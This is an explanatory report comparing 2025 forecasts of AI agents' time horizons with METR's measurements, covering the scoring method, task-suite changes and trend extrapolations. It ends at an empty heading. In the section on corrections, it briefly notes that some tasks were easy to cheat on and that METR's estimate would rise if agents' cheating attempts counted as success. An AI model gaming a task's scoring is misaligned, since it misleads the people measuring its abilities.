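# How 2025 forecasts of AI agent time horizons compared with METR's measurements

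## What a time horizon is and how a forecast of it is scored

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert one hour. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, look at the results and continue until it submits an answer. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025.

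METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. During 2025, traders on the play-money market Manifold and people who published scenarios forecast what the time horizon would be around the end of the year. METR has since reported on the models of that period, so readers can now compare the forecasts with its measurements. The comparison is complicated because METR's number is an estimate from a fitted curve and because a forecast can be wrong in several ways.

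### From timed experts to a fitted curve

To measure time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are open-ended machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take only seconds, because the oldest models fail at anything longer. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours. A program scores every solution.

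METR then timed people on most of these tasks. Its contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and on the longer tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which keeps a single slow attempt from dominating. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

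Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts may make their estimates of how long the long tasks take too short, because many experts gave up on those tasks. This would make the models look weaker than they are. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan also questioned what time measures. He told Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the paper, that people who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer to do so than people who can multiply need for 67 times 34, although the equation is in some sense harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, leaving something closer to the number of actions a task requires, but he called this speculative.

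Next, the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure; where a task gives partial scores, METR sets a pass mark at human performance. For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each agent. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of size n the weight 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

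The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and needs no new data. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its argument is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With natural logarithms in the formula, this gives

80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

An invented agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 1 and 0.77. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons, so forecasters have to specify which horizon they are predicting.

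The exact ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also remarks on the gap between them, and its title suggests another shape. If success had a half-life of h, the chance of success would halve each time the task length grew by h, and the 50% horizon would be only about three times the 80% horizon.

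In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The enlarged suite is called Time Horizon 1.1 and the original Time Horizon 1.0, and the same model has a different time horizon on each. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update for METR in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has now added tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The two earlier suites are the relevant ones for forecasts made in 2025.

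Forecasts often predict the record horizon, which is the longest 50% time horizon that METR has reported for any model up to a given date. The record depends on METR's schedule as well as on the models. According to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. A model released in December might therefore not count towards the record until February.

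### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a human expert needs for a task. Agents are typically several times faster than that on tasks they complete. An agent's running time does not enter the formula, and an agent could run all night and still fail a ten-minute task. People often misinterpreted METR's original plot, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America. One misreading, which METR rejects, is that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours.

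A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved around a third every time and failed around a third every time. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

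The human in the comparison is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. Agents also do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear success criteria or a changing environment. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such features, and each additional feature went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. These limits matter a great deal for inferring from the time horizon when AI will take over real jobs, but less for grading a forecast of the time horizon itself, which is compared only with METR's published value.

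### Errors in doublings

Suppose a forecaster expects a record horizon of 2 hours at the end of the year and METR reports 4 hours. One could say that the forecast was two hours too low. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, it is more useful to count how many doublings lie between forecast and outcome:

error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast)

In the example, the error is log₂(4/2) = +1. A positive error means the forecast was too low, and a negative error means it was too high. A forecast of 8 hours would have an error of −1, and a forecast of 3 hours would have an error of +0.42. The 2-hour and 8-hour forecasts miss by the same factor, although the first is off by two hours and the second by four.

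Errors measured in doublings can also be converted to calendar time. If the trend doubles every seven months, an error of +1 doubling means that the forecaster was about seven months behind it. The error can come from a wrong starting level or a wrong growth rate, and over long periods the growth rate matters far more. Kwa and colleagues calculate both effects for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. Halving that starting value would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Over less than a year, the two mistakes can produce similar errors.

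It would be unwise to rank two forecasters whose forecasts differ by a quarter of a doubling, because the measurements themselves have shifted by more than that. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

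A more basic objection is that doublings may not all be equally hard. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. This is a limited problem for the 2025 forecasts, since the best models had already passed 30 minutes when METR published the measure. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between difficulty and human time is not guaranteed to stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has so far.

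### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts give probabilities rather than a single figure that could be used in the formula above. On Manifold, users trade shares that pay a fixed sum if a given answer turns out to be right, so a share priced at 70% of that sum implies a 70% probability. Manifold uses play money, so traders have less reason to correct a mistaken price than they would with real money.

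The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a market gives a 70% chance that the record horizon will pass 4 hours by the end of the year, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if that happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

For a question with several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared gaps between each answer's probability and its result, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to "under 2 hours", 30% to "2 to 4 hours" and 20% to "over 4 hours", and the outcome is 3 hours. The score is 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78. This score can reach 2, so it is not comparable with the score of a yes-or-no question.

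The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The forecaster with 30% on the right answer scores ln 0.3 = −1.20. What distinguishes this score most from the Brier score is its severity towards people who were nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
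|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | −6.91 |

If an event happens, having given it a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% hardly changes the Brier score but lowers the logarithmic score further, and a probability of zero gives a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, where lower is better.

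Neither score accounts for how far a forecast was from the outcome. For example, suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance to "over 4 hours", which turns out to be correct. The first puts 60% on "2 to 4 hours" and 20% on "under 2 hours", while the second puts 20% on "2 to 4 hours" and 60% on "under 2 hours". Both receive a Brier score of 1.04 and a logarithmic score of −1.61, although the first was clearly closer. For a market with ranges as answers, it is therefore worth also calculating a rough central value and expressing its error in doublings.

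These scores mean little on their own, since a good score may reflect an easy question. A baseline shows what someone without special insight would have scored. When a question has several possible answers, the simplest baseline gives each one the same probability. With three answers, this baseline gets a Brier score of 0.67 and a logarithmic score of −1.10 whichever answer is right, so the forecaster above, with 0.78 and −1.20, did worse than the baseline on both. The baseline is not quite neutral, though, because the question writer chooses the ranges, and an open-ended range such as "over 4 hours" covers any number of doublings.

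For a point forecast, the natural baseline is a trend line. If the horizon is 1 hour and doubles every seven months, the trend predicts 4 hours after 14 months. If METR then reports 8 hours, the trend has an error of +1 doubling, and a forecaster who said 6 hours has improved on it with an error of +0.42. The choice of trend also matters, because trends fitted to different years have different slopes. Nguyen and Fithian also use a baseline when they score the fitted curves themselves. They predict agents' results on tasks not used in the fit, calculate Brier and logarithmic scores, and report the difference from a version of METR's own curve.

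### Accuracy, bias and calibration

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to the outcome, and bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction. Suppose one forecaster misses by one doubling four times, twice too high and twice too low, while another is half a doubling too low all four times. The second is more accurate, but only the second shows bias. A single forecast that is one doubling too low is evidence about accuracy on that occasion, but it cannot show whether the forecaster tends to forecast too low.

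Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. A well-calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Someone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as its probability is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. Checking calibration also takes many events. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, five or fewer will happen in about 15% of cases, and an observer could easily mistake this for overconfidence.

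The condition that the events are independent is hard to meet when forecasting time horizons. Ten markets on the record horizon at the end of the same year depend on the same few models and METR measurements, so one strong release in November can make all ten forecasts look too low.

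## What METR measured for the end of 2025

The last time horizon METR published in 2025 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Only some forecasts about the end of 2025 should be compared with this figure, because the correct outcome depends on the question's cut-off date and the version of METR's task suite. The possible outcomes range from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 6.6 hours, a difference of 1.3 doublings.

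### The record during 2025

Six models in turn held the record for the longest time horizon METR had measured. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet held it when METR introduced the metric in March. That model was followed by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | METR's report | Value published in 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0, as of January 2026 (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, as of January 2026 (95% interval) |
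|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | March | 59 min | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April | 16 April | 1 h 32 min | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | July | 20 July | 1 h 50 min | 109 min (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August | 6 August | 2 h 17 min | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 19 November | 2 h 42 min | 173 min (81–411) | – |
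| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 19 December | 4 h 49 min | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The report dates from April onwards come from the update log on METR's results page, and the last two columns come from the comparison METR published with the enlarged suite. The 59-minute value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 essay by the forum user shash42. In 2025, another forum user, tdko, relayed METR's values for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. METR's values changed slightly even on the original suite. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from 162 to 173 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 59 to 56, each a change of less than a tenth of a doubling.

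The record rose unevenly from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. Measured in doublings, more than a third of the rise came on 19 December, when METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5. A market that closed on 15 December would have settled on 2 hours 42 minutes. Every market that closed at the end of the year would have settled on the same figure if the evaluation had taken METR two more weeks.

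Many releases did not raise the record time horizon. According to tdko, METR put Claude Opus 4 at 80 minutes, behind o3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1 hour 53 minutes, behind GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 39 minutes. Whether a forecast of the record is right therefore depends on the best of several models, and it can be right even if an average release is disappointing.

The 80% time horizon changed little at the end of 2025. METR estimated it at about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for GPT-5. METR then estimated 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the 80% record stayed the same in December while the 50% record nearly doubled. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six. The model's fitted curve was unusually flat, meaning that,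 compared with earlier models, it did better on long tasks than its results on short ones would suggest.

### Released in December, measured in February

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR added it to its results only on 4 February 2026. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) reports that METR measured a time horizon of 6.6 hours for the model at its "high" reasoning setting, with a 95% interval from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes. On 3 February, METR had added Gemini 3 Pro, another late-2025 model, and a new measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both had time horizons of about four hours, well below that of Claude Opus 4.5.

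"The time horizon at the end of 2025" can therefore mean two things. The longest horizon METR had reported by 31 December 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The longest horizon of any model released by that date was 6.6 hours, as first published, which is 0.45 doublings higher. About a third of this gap comes from the change of suite, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 320 minutes, and the rest comes from GPT-5.2 outperforming Claude Opus 4.5.

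A question about reported values can close on time, but its answer depends on METR's schedule. A question about released models is closer to what most people want to know about AI progress, but it has no obvious closing date, because METR could measure another 2025 model years later. METR calculated horizons on the original suite only for models up to November 2025, so GPT-5.2 has no value on that suite.

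### The new suite and the March 2026 fix

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or the estimated human time of 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The effect on time horizons varied widely between models. GPT-5 gained 55%, or 0.63 doublings, and o3 gained 29%, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 7%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 35%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

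The choice of suite matters more for some forecasts than for others. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by 2.37 doublings on the original suite and 2.42 on the new one, so a growth rate predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the spring of 2025 looks about equally accurate on both. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew by 1.07 doublings on the original suite but only 0.58 on the new one. For an autumn forecast that started from GPT-5, using the new suite almost halves the measured growth.

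METR also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To isolate the effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. METR concluded that the software explains only a small part of the changes between suites. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result shows that rerunning a model on the same tasks can shift its horizon by 0.4 doublings.

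The correction of March 2026 concerned the curve fit. METR's method is supposed to choose h and β, the horizon and the slope, so that the curve makes the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. The standard measure of this is the log-likelihood. As METR explains, its code instead maximised, up to constant factors,

C · log-likelihood − β²

with C = 10. The second term is a penalty on steep slopes, and with C at 10 it was large enough to flatten every curve a little. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. For weak models the 50% horizon tended to come out too short, and 80% horizons were generally too short for all models. METR has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

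For Claude Opus 4.5, the resulting cut of up to 20% implies a current time horizon between 4 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. A 10% cut would bring it to 4 hours 48 minutes, almost exactly its December 2025 value. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives about 5.3 to 6.6 hours.

### Year-end values by question wording

The following table lists the defensible outcomes. The last column gives each one's distance from 4 hours 49 minutes, in doublings.

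| What the question asks for | Suite and version | Model | Outcome | Distance from 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon reported by mid-December 2025 | 1.0, as published | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | −0.83 |
| Longest horizon reported by 31 December 2025 | 1.0, as published | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 0 |
| The same model, measured again | 1.1, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | +0.15 |
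| The same model, after the fix | 1.1, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 16 min to 5 h 20 min | −0.17 to +0.15 |
| Longest horizon of any model released by 31 December 2025 | 1.1, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6.6 h | +0.45 |
| The same, after the fix | 1.1, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 5.3 to 6.6 h | +0.13 to +0.45 |

If a forecast's resolution criteria name a date and a source, they determine which row applies. Otherwise, 4 hours 49 minutes is the most natural outcome for a forecast made in 2025, because the forecaster was looking at the original suite and could not have known how METR would change it. The GPT-5.2 rows are the better choice for forecasts about the models themselves. The end-of-year rows differ from one another by at most about 0.6 doublings, so a forecast that was a full doubling too low for one was too low for all of them. A forecast within half a doubling can change from too low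 to too high depending on the wording.

### How large a miss has to be

All these outcomes are estimates with wide margins of error. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a note on the measure's limits by one of the original paper's main authors. He stands by the core results, including roughly sixfold growth in nine months, but thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, some of them more than once, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve to the result. After many repetitions, the spread of the horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. According to METR, the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in the results, often a factor of two in both directions.

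For Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, the interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. In doublings, this is

log₂(320/170) ≈ 0.9 below and log₂(729/320) ≈ 1.2 above.

A forecast of 3 hours would have an error of +0.83 doublings against METR's estimate of 320 minutes, but 3 hours lies inside the interval, so the forecaster may have been right about the model and wrong only about METR's estimate of it. The same is true of a forecast of 12 hours. A forecast of 2 hours, with an error of +1.4 doublings, lies outside the interval. A miss of less than about one doubling is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster misjudged AI progress. It still counts in full when a market pays out on the published number, regardless of the interval.

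On the original suite, the interval was wider still, 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above. Its upper end, about 21 hours, reflects a shortage of long tasks more than Claude Opus 4.5's performance. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November had already shown that the suite could not measure much longer horizons. For that evaluation, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, even though picking the luckiest results biases the figure upwards. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) likewise describes tasks that mostly take people eight hours or less, many of which the best models could already complete. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

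In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the record moved during most of 2025, and that nobody should draw large conclusions from so few. The point is fair, although the fit also uses results on shorter and longer tasks, and the bootstrap intervals are already wide because tasks are scarce. The objection is a stronger reason to read the plot with its error bars than to doubt the measurements.

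Comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest. METR notes that errors in different measurements are highly correlated, because all models face the same tasks. If the suite's long tasks are unusually easy, METR would overestimate the horizons of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the growth between them would be less distorted than either horizon. This helps forecasters who extrapolated from an earlier METR value, since their starting point already included part of the error.

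The intervals leave out other errors, including noise in the task lengths, and these errors do not all bias the results in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates lie within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This lengthens the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the problem starts to matter only at the end of the 2025 record. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

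The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The logistic curve puts the chance of failure on very easy tasks near zero, but models do occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve too flat. According to METR, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The largest changes are for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model.

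Some corrections would lengthen the horizons. Removing seven tasks that METR found to be broken or ambiguous raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's by about the same percentage. But METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failed attempts, so this check could hardly have lowered the result. If cheating had counted as success, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 3 hours 50 minutes. The program used to run the model also affects the result. With OpenAI's own Codex program, METR's preliminary estimate was below one hour, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

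Together, METR's checks on the curve and the task lengths suggest that the published year-end values are more likely too high than too low. A forecast half a doubling below the published value is therefore probably closer to the true value than one half a doubling above it.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical paper of October 2026 provides an outside check, using alternative curves that allow difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. These curves considerably change the horizons of models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, they give nearly the same results as the paper's baseline. Every record holder of 2025 had a horizon of about an hour or more, so the year-end results hold up well in this respect. However, the check doesn't fully test METR's headline values, which give each AI its own slope, because the paper's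 baseline and alternatives all use one common slope for every AI. Nguyen and Fithian, like METR, found that a common slope predicts results on unseen tasks better.

Their paper also explains why more attempts would not make the estimates much more precise. If attempts at the same task were independent, as the simple logistic model assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An agent can usually either do a task or not, so later attempts add little information to the first. Narrower intervals require more tasks, especially long ones with measured human times. In the enlarged suite, 29% of the tasks have no valid timing.

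## METR's trend lines and a market on beating them

Extending the trend lines in METR's March 2025 paper by nine months gives a forecast for the end of that year, though the paper doesn't make one itself. The result depends heavily on how one extends them. The long-run trend gives a leading model in late November 2025 a time horizon of about 98 minutes. The faster pace of 2024, applied to the best model when the paper came out, gives about 280 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November.

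### Extending the lines to November 2025

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the models' time horizons against their release dates. In the original version of the paper, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the line doubles every 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. A forecaster also needs a starting value:

forecast = starting value · 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

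A convenient starting date is 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trend line then stood at about 40 minutes, according to the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, who used this value in a Manifold market discussed below. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, on 24 November. At the long-run rate, the time horizon would have doubled 1.29 times by then, reaching 40 · 2^1.29, or about 98 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes, so the error is log₂(289/98), or about +1.6 doublings. METR reported this measurement on 19 December, but the comparison uses 24 November because METR's trend line is based on release dates.

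Even at the fastest rate within the margin of error on the 212-day doubling time, one doubling every 171 days, the line reaches only 121 minutes, and the forecast's error is still +1.3.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, well above the trend line. Extrapolating from 59 minutes at the long-run rate gives 144 minutes, with an error of +1.0.

METR gave several estimates of the faster rate. An exploratory analysis of 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months, and the full set of tasks gave 104 days for models from the same year. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* described the seven-month trend as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". The following table shows the time horizon each rate implied for 24 November and its error, in doublings, relative to 289 minutes.

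| Doubling time | From the trend line (40 min) | Error | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 min) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (long-run trend) | 98 min | +1.6 | 144 min | +1.0 |
| 122 days (four months) | 189 min | +0.6 | 278 min | +0.1 |
| 104 days (2024 models, all tasks) | 247 min | +0.2 | 364 min | −0.3 |
| 91 days (three months) | 320 min | −0.1 | 472 min | −0.7 |

Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the trend line raises every forecast by 0.56 doublings. The effect of replacing the long-run rate with the four-month rate grows over time, from zero on the first day to 0.95 doublings by 24 November. The two effects are equal after about 161 days, in early August. The rate therefore mattered more for a year-end forecast, but the starting point also had a substantial effect. In METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks, by contrast, the rate matters far more than the starting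 point.

About 0.56 doublings of the long-run line's +1.6 error existed before any new model came out, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already that far above the line. The other 1.0 arose because the horizon then doubled more often than once every 212 days.

The trend line was a poor starting point for forecasting the record horizon, because the record cannot fall. The line averages over models above and below it, and a model that stands out may owe part of its lead to luck, so the next one could score lower, but the record would stand. At the long-run rate, the line would have reached 59 minutes only in late June. Anyone who read it as a forecast of the record was predicting, for the first four months, a lower record than METR had already reported.

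### How much one model decided

The near-perfect result for the four-month rate depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.5. The next table shows the same comparison for earlier record holders, using the horizons METR first published.

| Model | Horizon | Long-run line from 40 min (error) | Four-month rate from 59 min (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April | 92 min | 47 min (+1.0) | 79 min (+0.2) |
| GPT-5, August | 137 min | 68 min (+1.0) | 150 min (−0.1) |
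| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November | 162 min | 96 min (+0.8) | 270 min (−0.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 289 min | 98 min (+1.6) | 278 min (+0.1) |

At the beginning of December, before METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, the four-month rate looked too fast. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 0.7 doublings below that rate's forecast. The slower long-run rate, with its higher starting point at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looked better because it gave 142 minutes for the same day, only 0.2 doublings too low.

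Between o3 and GPT-5, the record time horizon doubled about once every 200 days, close to the long-run trend. Most of the excess over that trend came from o3 in April and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The average doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was 119 days, but that average depends only on those two models. The long-run line, read directly from the plot, was too low by at least three quarters of a doubling for all four models.

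The long-run and four-month doubling rates both overestimated the 80% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a long-run doubling time of 213 days for this measure, almost the same as for the 50% horizon, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that trend to late November gives 36 minutes, slightly above METR's estimates for both November record holders, which were about 30 minutes or less. The four-month rate gives 71 minutes, more than twice METR's estimates. METR's later checks suggest that its 80% values were too short, which may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone who applied the four-month rate to both measures in March 2025 would have been about right on the 50% horizon but far too high on the 80% horizon.

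### Which rate METR trusted

METR emphasized the long-run rate and treated the faster one as a possibility. Kwa and colleagues thought the gap between the newest models and the long-run line was hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they changed the method, for example by giving partial credit. They were much less confident in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only six models.

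In METR's exploratory work, the horizon doubled about every six months for models from 2023 and 2024 plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about every three months for 2024 models alone. METR concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust. Adding the seconds-long tasks then let METR extend the series back to GPT-2, from 2019. The longer series gave the 212-day doubling time, close to the 191 days for models since 2023 on the longer tasks alone.

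METR saw this agreement as support for the long-run trend, but the support is weaker than it appears. Both series combine the slower growth of 2023 with the faster growth of 2024, so an acceleration that began in 2024 would show up only faintly in either.

METR did publish dates based on both rates, though for a more distant milestone. On the long-run trend, AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) in late 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The 2024–2025 trend gave a 50% probability of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028. METR added that the intervals didn't account for future changes in the trend, which it considered one of the main sources of its uncertainty.

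METR leaned towards expecting time horizons to grow faster. Developers had begun to train models to take many actions in sequence, rewarding them when the final result was right. Kwa and colleagues thought that this was more likely to raise the growth rate above that of 2019–2024 than to lower it, but that it might be a one-time gain. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat. They thought AI that speeds up AI research would matter once horizons reached tens of hours, which was too far off to affect a forecast for 2025.

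The paper therefore gave readers some reason to expect growth faster than one doubling every 212 days, but no strong reason to rely on a doubling time of four months. A forecast that started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave both rates equal weight would have been 200 minutes, the midpoint in doublings. Its error would have been +0.5, half that of the long-run rate from the same starting point.

The 2025 results later moved METR's own estimates towards the faster rate. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time for models since 2023 at 165 days on its original task suite and 131 days on the enlarged one, so the change of tasks accounts for part of the apparent acceleration. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after that update, calls METR's early remark about a doubling every three to five months "pretty speculative" because the trend was based on six data points. It takes the update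 as confirmation of that remark, with a doubling every four months for models of 2024 and 2025, but expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. These newer fits describe the acceleration well, but they don't test whether anyone could have foreseen it, because they include the models that a forecaster in March 2025 had to predict.

Such a test requires fitting the trend to earlier models only and comparing it with later ones. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy. They took METR's values from the enlarged suite and fitted a line to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024. All eight later models lay above the line. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, an error of +1.85 doublings.

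This is somewhat larger than the +1.6 for METR's long-run line in November 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the series Malo and colleagues used runs to models released in April 2026, which gave their line more time to fall behind. Eight out of eight is also less impressive than it sounds, because a new leading model is usually at least about as good as the previous best. Once one model is far above a slowly rising line, its successors will probably be above it too. Malo and colleagues also warn that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may affect the result.

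Their test shows that the old models from 2019 and 2020 weren't the only reason the long-run line was too low, because a line based on the two most recent years was also much too low. Only a fit restricted to 2024 would have produced the faster rate, and METR had the least data for that fit.

### A market on reaching 80 minutes

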